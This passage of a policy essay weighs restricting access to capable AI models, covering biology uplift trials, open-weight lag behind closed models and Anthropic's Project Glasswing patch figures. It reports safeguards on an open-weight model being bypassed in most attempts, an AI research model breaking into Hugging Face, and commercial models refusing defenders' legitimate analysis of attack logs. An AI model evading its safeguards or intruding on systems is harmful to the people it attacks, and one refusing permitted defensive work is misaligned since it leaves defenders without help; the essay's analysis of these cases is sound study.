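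Bostrom considers four ways to stabilise a vulnerable world. He rejects a general halt to technological development as unrealistic and ruinous, though he would slow especially dangerous research and speed up protective research. He also expects little from changing people's motives, since one person still intent on destruction may be enough to cause it. He estimates that halving the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would cause such destruction, might reduce the risk from this kind of technology by only 5% or 10%.

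That leaves much stronger policing and much stronger global governance. As an example of such policing, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software analyses the recordings, and officers step in when it flags something suspicious. He calculates that at $140 per person a year, covering the whole world would cost less than 1% of world output. Some threats would also require an authority able to make every state comply, because a single state that failed to police its people could shelter the attacker.

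His narrower proposals for biology are more realistic. They include background checks on staff in some laboratories, licences for amateur biologists, and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, so that people do not buy the machines themselves. He thinks staff checks could help most in the early years of a dangerous technology, while using it still takes specialist skill. That would give governments time to prepare for when non-specialists can use it.

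Bostrom raises the most obvious objection to mass surveillance, that it could protect despots from rebellion. He also warns that if the wrong people captured a world government, no rival state would be left to show a better way. He doesn't say whether the protection would be worth these risks. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Milan Ćirković argues that totalitarian rule radicalises a significant part of the apocalyptic residual, so a surveillance state could create more of the people it was meant to catch. His evidence is thin, since his main illustration is a character in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Still, even a small effect would matter if a single attacker were enough to cause the harm.

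Ćirković also thinks the urn is misleading because inventions grow out of earlier ones rather than arriving at random. Researchers could therefore map which lines of work lead towards danger and regulate them before anyone gets there. This view is more hopeful for AI than Bostrom's, because a developer can test what a model can do before releasing it.

In the Overcoming Bias post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson doubts that the danger is growing. He has yet to see a data series showing that individuals and small groups are becoming able to do more damage with guns, germs, planes or computers. He also worries that extreme cases make bad policy. His demand for data is fair, but records of past attacks are weak evidence about a capability that nobody has had before. His point about extreme cases is harder to dismiss. People can imagine a catastrophe for almost any technology,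 so restricting a particular tool requires evidence that it makes that catastrophe more likely.

### How the number of users changes the risk

A hypothetical example shows why the number of users matters so much. Suppose each user of a model has a probability p of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The probability that none of N users causes one is (1 − p)^N, so the probability of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

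Suppose p, the chance that a given user causes a catastrophe in a year, is one in 100 million. With 10 million users, the chance of a catastrophe is about 9.5% a year. With 500 approved users, it is about 0.0005%. The table repeats the calculation for other invented values of p.

| Chance per user per year | 500 users | 100,000 users | 10 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 10 million | 0.005% | 1% | 63% |
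| One in 100 million | 0.0005% | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| One in a billion | 0.00005% | 0.01% | 1% |

If p is one in 100 million, defences would have to stop about 99.995% of attempts to offset the increase in access from 500 users to 10 million, because 500 is 0.005% of 10 million. Even a defence that stopped 99% would leave the annual risk at 0.1%, which is 200 times the risk with 500 users. Wide access might also help honest researchers improve the defences, but if they halved every attacker's chance of success, the annual risk with 10 million users would still be 4.9%.

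The calculation assumes that all users have the same p, that they act independently, and that people refused access cannot get the capability elsewhere. None of these assumptions fully holds in practice.

When each user's chance of causing a catastrophe is small, the total risk depends almost entirely on the sum of those chances. The same 9.5% could therefore come from a hundred people who each have a one-in-a-thousand chance, while the other users pose no risk. Excluding those hundred would then remove the whole risk without affecting anyone else, which is the appeal of vetted access, but the developer would have to recognise them. Approved users may also be more dangerous individually, because they tend to be more skilled. If each of the 500 approved users were a thousand times as likely as the average user to cause a catastrophe, the risk from the group would be 0.5% a year, still much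 lower than 9.5%.

Bostrom expects that one spectacular attack would give other people the idea, which would raise p for everyone afterwards. But a shared obstacle, such as a material that nobody can buy, could stop every attacker at once, and the formula would then overstate the risk.

The assumption about other sources matters most when deciding whether to restrict access. If most of the 10 million could get a comparable model from another developer, limiting this one to 500 people would barely reduce the risk.

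### The dispute about biology

Biology is the field where p matters most and is most disputed. In his reply to the open letter, published by Anthropic, Amodei worries that sufficiently capable models could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. His example is Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and deliver Covid-19 vaccines. An attacker needs to succeed only once, while defenders have to develop a vaccine that works, make it and get it to enough people.

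Michael Frank's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI*, published by the Wilson Center, argues that the real limits on biological weapons lie outside the model and include hands-on expertise, laboratory access, materials, equipment, the screening of DNA orders and the chance of detection. Frank wants Congress to strengthen biosecurity controls directly and leave open models alone. He is right that a model does not give its user a laboratory. But hands-on expertise differs from the other items because a good enough AI tutor might be able to teach it, whereas a control on purchases stays in place however good the models become.

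Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether AI can teach beginners to do laboratory work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews the research. Early studies mainly covered information and planning. OpenAI tested 100 people and found that GPT-4 gave them at most a slight advantage over the internet alone, which was not statistically significant. The research institute RAND found no significant difference between attack plans made with and without AI.

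Models then improved quickly. A researcher at the evaluation group METR (2026) recalls that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. It was still unclear whether a beginner could use such answers to succeed in the laboratory, so the researcher helped run a trial in summer 2025.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that trial, which randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. For eight weeks, the participants worked without guidance on laboratory tasks that represented the skills a misuser would need. The assessors did not know which group each sample came from.

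Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks and generally got further through the steps, but only one of these differences came close to statistical significance. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (less likely with AI) to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

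The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn beginners into competent laboratory workers in eight weeks. It is weaker evidence that AI made no difference, because so few people finished the core tasks that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Biology experts and practised forecasters overestimated both the beginners and the help they would get from AI, expecting 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to finish. Hong and colleagues also provided the laboratory and materials, so they tested only one of the obstacles that Frank lists.

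Later work has made the result less reassuring. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. They found that the models had often given wrong advice, which may explain some of the failures that others had attributed to a lack of hands-on skill. The 2026 models they examined no longer made several of these mistakes, so they think a new trial could find a larger effect. It might not, since someone who gets the right advice can still fail in the lab. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) draw on their team's roughly 60 years of laboratory experience to argue that biosecurity specialists may be relying too heavily on attackers' inexperience.

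The British government's AI Security Institute is more worried still. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, the institute found that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible laboratory protocol as non-experts with only the internet. Its internal studies also found that novices could succeed at difficult laboratory tasks. The protocol result fits the pattern that Chan and colleagues describe, in which AI helps much more with work on a computer than with work by hand. In one 2026 study they cite, novices with AI were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices without it. The result for laboratory tasks is harder to interpret without a comparison group, because a novice who succeeds with AI might have succeeded without it, as five people did in Hong and colleagues' trial.

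Beginners may also be the wrong people to study. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with some university training in biology could gain more from AI than complete novices, because they ask better questions and can spot wrong answers. They expect lone attackers to gain mainly information, while organised groups can pool their skills and equipment to make more use of the same help. Insiders, such as laboratory staff, can bypass many checks. In its plan for defending against AI-enabled biological attacks, RAND (2026) similarly says that cutting off materials and information may stop a lone individual with few resources, but a well-funded group may respond more to the cost of an attack or the risk of getting caught.

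Even an accurate measure of how much AI helps would not be enough to determine p. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful, a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely. Presumably they expected other obstacles to still stop most attackers, and most people who learn laboratory skills have no wish to hurt anyone. In the invented example, doubling p would still raise the annual risk with 10 million users from 9.5% to 18%.

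No trial of a few hundred people could tell whether p is one in 100 million or one in 10 million, though the annual risk in the table is 9.5% in the first case and 63% in the second. Developers have had to make decisions without knowing p. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices trying to make biological weapons. That seems sensible for a capability with which one success could be catastrophic, but a poor rule for a tool that could at worst help someone deface a website.

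The evidence does not justify restricting everything AI can do in biology. Chan and colleagues know of no published study in which AI has designed a new human pathogen and researchers have shown that it works. They would focus on the small set of capabilities linked to large-scale harm, partly because the same technology speeds up work on vaccines and medicines. RAND's warning about timing supports some caution now, since several of the safeguards it recommends will take years to build. Restricting only the capabilities linked to large-scale harm would leave most researchers free to work as before, and almost no one else who asks a model about biology would notice.

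## Third test: whom would a restriction delay?

The calculation with 10 million users assumed that people refused access could not get the capability elsewhere. In practice, many can wait for a rival's model, steal one or pay somebody who already has access. A restriction therefore mostly delays people, and it delays some longer than others. If a criminal group needs six months to get the capability another way and a small hospital needs two years, the criminals will have it for eighteen months before the hospital does.

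### Marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out the usual way to account for other tools people could use instead of a restricted model. It defines marginal risk as the risk of deliberate misuse that an open model adds to what closed models or older technology, such as web search, already allow. If a chatbot explains something about a virus that is also on Wikipedia, the explanation adds little risk, even if it looks alarming.

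To estimate marginal risk, an analyst names the threat and the people who would carry it out, then works out how much of the harm already happens and how well society defends against it. The analyst then asks what the open model adds, how easily defenders could adapt, and which assumptions the answer depends on. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies against these steps and found six of them incomplete. Those six may still have been right about the danger, but they hadn't shown that open models increased it.

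The method can give opposite answers for two kinds of misuse. Attackers had used automated tools to search for software flaws for years, so in early 2024 Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little risk there. The answer was different for sexual images of real people made without their consent. People could already make these in Photoshop, but an open image model tuned to one person's face let people with no skill make them, and such models ran on an ordinary phone.

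The judgement about software didn't last. Kapoor and colleagues had explicitly assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the offence-defence balance would not change dramatically. But by the summer of 2026 anyone could download a model that built working attacks, so an estimate of marginal risk should state when it was made.

The baseline is another weakness. If developers compare each new model only with the best one already available, ten successive releases could all pass the test because each adds very little, even if together they add a great deal. Comparing each release with what was available at a fixed point, such as a year earlier, would catch this. Kapoor and colleagues say their framework can't settle whether to release a model, because it doesn't weigh the risk against the benefits or consider the downsides of withholding the model. It also gives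 one answer for the whole of society, so it doesn't show who receives the extra capability.

### Who finds a substitute, and when

Commey (2026) considers three groups separately in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can steal a model's weights, buy access through intermediaries or use a foreign model. Dispersed defenders, such as volunteer software maintainers and small organisations, often have none of these options. Opportunistic misusers will do harm with a tool that is easy to get but won't go to much trouble to find one.

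Commey asks how long each group would wait for an adequate substitute, meaning a model good enough for the task. He assumes that a group still waiting has the same chance of getting one in the next month, however long it has already waited. If the rate is λ a year, the average wait is 1/λ years, and the chance of having a substitute after t years is 1 − e^(−λt). His baseline rates are 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders.

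| Group | Average wait under restriction | Share with a substitute after one year | Share that only a release would have equipped by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 1.05 years | 61% | 39% |
| Dispersed defenders | 1.43 years | 50% | 50% |
| Opportunistic misusers | Very long | Close to 0% | Close to 100% |

Of the two groups that look for substitutes, defenders gain more from a release, because more of them would still have been waiting without it. This is the strongest argument against withholding a model. The strongest argument for withholding one is that opportunistic misusers, in the last row, gain nearly everything from a release.

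The defenders' lead in the table is small and depends on the two groups finding the model equally useful. Commey's baseline assumes it is slightly more useful to adversaries (1.10 units) than to defenders (0.95). With those weights, after one year a release adds 0.43 units to adversaries and 0.47 to defenders, but over any period shorter than about seven months it adds more to adversaries. Commey also credits defenders with extra protection when many independent people work on many different programs. With that credit, defenders gain more from the first day, so the comparison depends heavily on the size of the credit, which nobody has measured.

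Different rates can reverse the result. In one of Commey's examples, adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 0.2 a year and defenders at 1.5. After a year, a release adds about 3.7 times as much capability to adversaries as to defenders. This could happen where defenders are large companies with good suppliers and adversaries are isolated, so restrictions may not always delay defenders more than adversaries.

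### Ranking four release policies

Knowing who gains the most capability isn't enough to decide what a developer should do, because some groups do more harm or good with the same tool. Commey therefore compares four policies: controlled access, which is hosted or vetted; a defender-first window, followed by release of the weights with safeguards; immediate release of the weights with safeguards; and immediate release with hardly any safeguards.

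Each policy's score is its benefits over time minus the harm, with a one-off deduction for open weights because nobody can recall them. The units are arbitrary, so only the order of the scores and the gaps between them matter. Commey repeated the comparison with 2,048 combinations of inputs and counted how often each policy came first.

| Policy | Score at baseline | Combinations in which it comes first |
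|---|---|---|
| Defender-first window, then open weights with safeguards | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Open weights with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% |

The best window at baseline lasts 1.72 years. Commey allowed at most two, and he warns against reading the length as a recommendation.

Controlled access overtakes an immediate release with safeguards if opportunistic misusers do about 60% more harm than the baseline assumes. Of the 2,048 combinations, controlled access ranks first in 2.5% of the quarter with the least opportunistic misuse and 38.2% of the quarter with the most. It ranks first less often when adversaries find substitutes faster, but this effect is smaller, with its share falling from 25.3% of the combinations where they are slowest to 12.9% where they are fastest.

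All these inputs are assumptions. Commey chose a range for each one, spread 2,048 points evenly over the ranges, and found that releasing weights with safeguards won at 43.6% of the points. That is not the probability that the policy is right. Controlled access won at 32.3% of the points when he widened the ranges and at 7.7% when he narrowed them. The model is more useful for showing which quantities matter than for choosing a policy.

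One of those quantities is how well safeguards on open weights work. Commey assumes that they prevent 62% of opportunistic misuse but that sophisticated users remove them. The 62% figure looks optimistic for current models. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the safeguards of an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai between 64% and 100% of the time. They work for Anthropic, which sells a rival model, but others report the same weakness. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes tests by the nonprofit SaferAI in which the previous version, GLM-5.2, refused none of the offensive hacking or risky biology tasks.

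Controlled access would score best of the four if the safeguards prevented no misuse and the rest of Commey's baseline stayed the same. The safeguards probably prevent some misuse, since a refusal may put off somebody who gives up after one attempt. But anyone who cites Commey in favour of open weights with safeguards should first show that the safeguards deter people.

The defender-first window helps only if defenders put their protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. At Commey's baseline, selected defenders need just under five months on average to do this, and a one-year window gives them about a 70% chance of finishing in time. If they needed two years on average and adversaries needed three months, the chance would be 11%, and even a window that never closed would not raise it much.

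### How long the delay has been in practice

Nobody has measured Commey's rates, but several groups have measured how long open-weight models take to match the best closed ones. Open-weight models are the substitute that most people can use, and their releases, unlike thefts, are publicly recorded.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures an open-weight model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first scored as high on an index that combines many tests. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out, so any single figure for it depends on the date.

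The gap has tended to be longer in cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's October 2026 analysis for the research group Epoch AI, found that GLM-5.3, the highest-scoring open-weight model, did as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. In July, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British institute AISI, had put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten in 2025. The two analyses used different tests and models, so their figures don't show that the gap widened between July and October.

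The lag in cybersecurity is not always longer than the lag overall. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, found in July that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from December 2025 overall but one from February 2026 in cybersecurity. Anyone judging a proposal should look at the lag in the capability at stake rather than a general score.

The size of the gap also depends on the kind of test. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on AISI's short hacking tasks but nearly seven months behind in a simulated company network, where a model must carry out a 32-step attack without help. AISI trusts the second result less because it comes from only a few simulations, and notes that they had no active defenders. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. One likely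 reason is that developers train their models, on purpose or not, on material that resembles the public questions. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz also thought in July that Moonshot's model did better on benchmarks than it would in practical use, and guessed it was about six months behind.

Raschka's figures leave out unreleased models, and closed labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If a lab withholds a model for three months, defenders could have had three more months with it than the published lag suggests.

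Anthropic's partners had Claude Mythos Preview from April 2026, and Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. In a test on the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs, GLM-5.3 built a complete working attack in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). The partners' head start therefore lasted somewhat under five months for this skill. Fasano and colleagues say that the partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software.

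In *The Oracle's Gambit*, a 24-week head start did best, but the attacker had no other source of a comparable model. That assumption is only slightly optimistic for attackers who can only download what others publish, but much too optimistic for those who can steal or buy access. Even at Commey's rate for sophisticated adversaries, which implies an average wait of more than a year for a substitute, about 35% would have one within 24 weeks.

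A restriction that can't last may still be worth having if defenders use the time. In June, when the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain and their closest intelligence partners were warning that AI speeds up attacks, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that restriction had become pointless. He was right that Mythos-level capability would soon be available to everyone, but GLM-5.3 was still two months away. In two months, a large company can test and install a great many updates.

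The measured lags also cast doubt on part of Commey's model, which assumes that each group finds substitutes independently and that opportunistic misusers find hardly any. But when a company publishes strong weights, all three groups can get them on the same day. In cybersecurity in 2026, a restriction on one company's model kept the capability from opportunistic misusers for only about half a year. The 100% in the last row of the first table therefore overstates what a release gives opportunistic misusers over a full year.

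However, as with Llama 3.1 405B, people who can download a model can't always run it. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for Kimi K3. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* covers a report by Mozilla, which promotes open models, that puts them 4.4 months behind overall. In Mozilla's figures, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. A state agency can buy the hardware, while a small clinic would have to pay a company to run the model, which may be cheap but means sending that company its data. Open weights can therefore give sophisticated adversaries the full model while some defenders can run only a weaker one themselves.

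A delay of a few months does less than it seems to prevent harms that one person could cause, but it still helps. In the invented example in which 10 million users created a 9.5% chance of catastrophe each year, keeping them out for five months would avoid a risk of about 4%. After that, users could turn to a substitute, and the full risk would return. To prevent this, governments would have to stop every developer from releasing the capability, which is why Amodei wants safety testing to be global. The cybersecurity figures don't show how long the delay would be in biology, and AISI warns against applying its results to other capabilities.

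### What makes the lag longer or shorter

Distillation, which the White House accused Moonshot of using, shortens the lag. It involves training a model on a stronger one's answers, which takes much less computing power than training from scratch. In the reply Anthropic published in July, Amodei wrote that distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of the American frontier, though not level with it. A company that sells hosted access therefore also sells answers that others can use to train a substitute.

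Mowshowitz thought that Moonshot had clearly distilled Anthropic's models, but that distillation accounted for only part of Kimi K3's strength. Kimi K3 was also the largest open model so far, and its score lay exactly on the trend line for Chinese models. GLM-5.3 is a better test of whether restricting access delays imitators, because only selected partners could use Mythos Preview. Z.ai still came close to it within five months, perhaps with the help of other models' answers, so limiting who can use a model seems to slow its imitators less than one might hope.

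Export controls on chips are meant to lengthen the lag by making it harder for Chinese companies to train strong models. Commey points out that such controls may slow the training of later models but can't stop a company from publishing one it has already trained. The United States has also both loosened and tightened its policy. In January 2026 the government began to review exports to some Chinese buyers case by case, for chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200, where it had previously presumed refusal. In May it confirmed that companies with Chinese headquarters need a licence wherever they operate.

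How long a restriction remains effective can also depend on a rival's choice. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). If it had held them back for a year, Anthropic's restriction would have been effective for much longer.

Lengthening the lag also delays defenders who rely on open models. If chip controls or a crackdown on distillation postponed the next strong open-weight model by six months, those defenders would wait six months longer unless someone gave them access to a closed one.

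### Evidence that a restriction delays the wrong people

In July 2026 an AI agent broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. To find out what had happened, the company's staff had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. They first tried commercial models, which refused because the records contained real attack commands, so they finished the work with GLM-5.2 on their own machines. OpenAI's investigation found that the intruder was mainly one of OpenAI's own research models, which it had run with reduced safeguards.

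Here the safeguards delayed the defender but not the attacker. Commey, who describes the incident, cautions that Hugging Face didn't name the companies whose models refused, and that nobody has compared the same investigation with and without refusals. The case shows that the problem is real, but not how often it happens or how many hours defenders lose to it.

Showing that a restriction delays defenders more than attackers would require the dates when each group obtained a comparable tool. The attackers' dates would have to come from investigations of break-ins, which sometimes recover the software and show which model it used. Developers already hold much of the evidence about defenders, including how long approved users waited, whom they turned down, and how often their models refused legitimate security work. If investigators kept finding comparable models in attackers' hands while hospitals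 were still on a waiting list, the restriction would be doing harm. Commey lists most of these quantities as unmeasured, along with the number of attackers who would get such a tool only through a public release.

Researchers can use the release of GLM-5.3 to estimate that last number. If the limits on Mythos Preview were holding back many low-skilled attackers, attacks of the kind that both models can build should have risen in the months after August, and much of the rise should have come from people who hadn't attempted such attacks before. If little changed, either the attackers already had something as good or they lacked the interest or the skill to use it. Total attack counts were already rising, so researchers would have to compare the kinds of attack that GLM-5.3 makes easier with the kinds it doesn't.

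Some attacks are built from security fixes that users haven't received yet. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October test in which GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks before the updates reached users. It succeeded for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Attackers can already do this with an open model that nobody can recall, so restricting another company's model would not prevent it and would mainly slow the people trying to ship fixes faster. The same restriction might still be worthwhile against attacks that break into a company's whole network without human help, where open models lag further behind.

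A developer that wants to restrict a model could publish which groups it expects the restriction to delay, what substitutes each group has, and when it expects them to catch up. Commey would have the developer reconsider the decision whenever a comparable foreign model appears, the cost of running such a model falls sharply, or defenders fail to deliver the protection that justified the delay.

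## Fourth test: can defenders turn access into protection?

Early access or a public release helps defenders only if they use the tool to write fixes and then get them installed. In 2026, Anthropic gave defenders access first on a large scale through Project Glasswing, and published enough figures to show where fixes are held up.

### What Anthropic gave, and to whom

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026, after concluding that its Mythos Preview model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and that other developers would soon have similar models. *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven partners that received the model, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also received it, and could use it to search their own systems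 and open-source code for flaws.

Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model, which participants could use to write patches as well as find flaws. It donated only $4 million to groups that support open-source software and rely heavily on volunteers.

One flaw the model found had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. It let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another, 16 years old, was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. Maintainers had patched both by the time of the announcement.

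After a month, most partners had each found hundreds of flaws rated high or critical, the industry's top two severity grades. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical, and its team thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers do. A partner bank used the model to help stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million. But the update that Anthropic published on 22 May doesn't give the total number of flaws the partners had fixed. The closest figure it gives is for Palo Alto Networks, a security company, whose latest release contained more than five times as many patches as usual.

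In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including some in power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people. In October the company moved the members into a broader access programme for security professionals.

### From 6,202 suspected flaws to 75 repairs

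Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. This work is easier to follow because the company published a count for each stage. The table shows the counts for the more serious flaws as of 22 May.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Flaws that Mythos Preview rated high or critical | 6,202 |
| Flaws from that group that human reviewers had assessed | 1,752 |
| Flaws that reviewers confirmed as real | 1,587 |
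| Flaws that reviewers confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| High or critical flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Reported flaws that maintainers had patched | 75 |

Six outside security firms did most of the assessments. A reviewer had to reproduce the flaw and rate its severity again, then check whether a fix already existed and write a detailed report. About nine in ten flaws proved real, but reviewers agreed with the high or critical rating for only 62%. If the same rate held for the unassessed flaws, Mythos Preview would have found nearly 3,900 high or critical ones.

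So only about one in seven of the serious flaws that Anthropic probably knew of had reached the people who could repair them, and those people had patched about one in seven of what they received. Overloaded volunteers explain only part of the gap. An equally large part arose before any volunteer had heard of the flaw, while Anthropic and the firms were still checking. (The 530 include 175 that Anthropic had passed on without a check, at the maintainers' request, so the proportions are rough.)

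Anthropic had good reason to check carefully. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, open-source projects had known AI-generated security reports mostly as a nuisance a few months earlier. Anyone could easily prompt a model to find a "problem", while the project had to spend time and money establishing that it didn't exist. Even when the reports were careful, some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

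### The figures by November

The count of 75 patches was early, since most of the usual 90 days before publication still remained on 22 May. Anthropic also thought it was missing some patches, because maintainers don't always announce them. It put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks, but that average presumably covers only flaws that already had a patch, so it leaves out the slow ones.

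Later figures cover flaws of all severities. The Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* includes the May figures for reports and patches, and Anthropic updated its public dashboard on 2 November.

| Open-source flaws of all severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws that Claude models had found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
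| Flaws that maintainers had patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched flaws as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

The share doubled, but many of the 5,087 reports were recent, so 12% understates how often maintainers eventually act. A more generous calculation counts only the 1,596 reports that Anthropic had sent by 22 May, whose 90 days ended in August. Even if all 629 patches belonged to those reports, maintainers would have fixed 39% of them after more than five months. The true share could be somewhat higher, because Anthropic has since stopped counting duplicate reports and probably still misses some repairs. It could also be far lower, since some of the 629 patches must be for later reports. In the toy model from the first test, better tools for both sides never reduce the number of open flaws if defenders fix half or fewer of those they find.

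Maintainers had not replied to about 29% of the reports. A patch on the dashboard means that the maintainers have released a fix, but users may not have installed it.

The defenders' head start largely ended in August with the release of GLM-5.3, which anyone could download and use to find many of the same flaws. The project had told maintainers about thousands of flaws, but most were still unpatched at that point. In early September Anthropic's dashboard still listed only 421 as patched.

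### Owners who repair their own code

Mozilla got much further with its Firefox browser. Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026) reports that Mozilla's engineers fixed 423 flaws in April, compared with an average of 21.5 a month in 2025. AI had found 271 of them, including 180 high-severity flaws, which an attacker could exploit if a user visited a malicious page. The previous model, Opus 4.6, had led to 22 security fixes in an earlier version of Firefox. The 271 include only flaws that Mozilla fixed, so they don't give a success rate, but probably no volunteer project in Anthropic's scan repaired as many in a month.

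Mozilla could do this because it had enough people. More than 100 contributed code to the fixes, according to Help Net Security's *What Mozilla learned running an AI security bug hunting pipeline on Firefox*. During the earlier work with Opus 4.6, a Mozilla researcher encouraged Anthropic to send all its findings in bulk without validating each one, whereas the overstretched maintainers had asked for the opposite. An organisation with engineers and a way of sorting reports can use a volume that would overwhelm a volunteer.

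Companies using a weaker, public model also repaired a lot of code. Anthropic sells Claude Security, a tool that scans a customer's code and proposes fixes. In its first three weeks, customers used it with Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws, over twenty times as many as open-source maintainers had patched in Anthropic's scan by then. Anthropic attributes most of the difference to the companies fixing their own code. It didn't publish how many flaws the tool found, how serious they were or how many companies took part, so the share repaired is unknown. Still, the comparison suggests that model strength wasn't what limited repairs, since companies with a good public model patched more flaws than volunteers with restricted access to the best one.

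The most important difference is ownership. A company that finds a flaw in its own program can order an engineer to fix it, but nobody can order an unpaid volunteer to do so. "There's no one you can call," a Red Hat vice president told TechTarget in *Red Hat and IBM, Chainguard take on OSS security risk* (2026). The article notes that some critical open-source projects have only a handful of unpaid maintainers, or none, although more than 90% of the 500 largest American companies run open-source software.

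Owners also know their code well enough to tell whether an outsider could reach the faulty line, and they usually have tests that show whether a fix has broken something else. An open-source maintainer may know the code just as well but has to allow for thousands of unfamiliar systems that use it.

The repaired program must then reach its users. Firefox installs updates automatically by default, so Mozilla can protect most of its users within days of finishing a patch. Fixing a component inside other products takes much longer. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a piece of encryption software on billions of devices, that would have let an attacker forge the certificate that proves a bank's website is genuine. The wolfSSL developers released a fix, but each manufacturer then had to add it to its own product and send out an update, which each owner had to install.

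Open-source projects also work in public, so attackers can use AI agents to develop an attack from a fix before users have that fix, as InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) describes. A company that fixes a program running only on its own servers doesn't have this problem.

### Whether outsiders can check the figures

Nearly all these numbers come from Anthropic, which sells the model. In April, the security expert Bruce Schneier called Mozilla's 271 fixes an extraordinary number. He was much less impressed by June, when he wrote *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier, 2026). He pointed out that maintainers had patched almost none of the open-source flaws, found "something fishy about the data that I don't understand", and objected that Anthropic was withholding the details and asking people to trust it. He also denied that Mythos Preview was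 better at finding flaws than other models, but offered no evidence in the post.

Anthropic's main answer, which it had already given in May, is that publishing the details of an unpatched flaw would help attackers. It also runs a public ledger meant to let others check its claims later. For each finding, the ledger lists a hash, a string of characters computed from the full description that would change if even one letter of the description did. When Anthropic eventually publishes the description, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the text hasn't changed since the hash was published. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains how to do this check.

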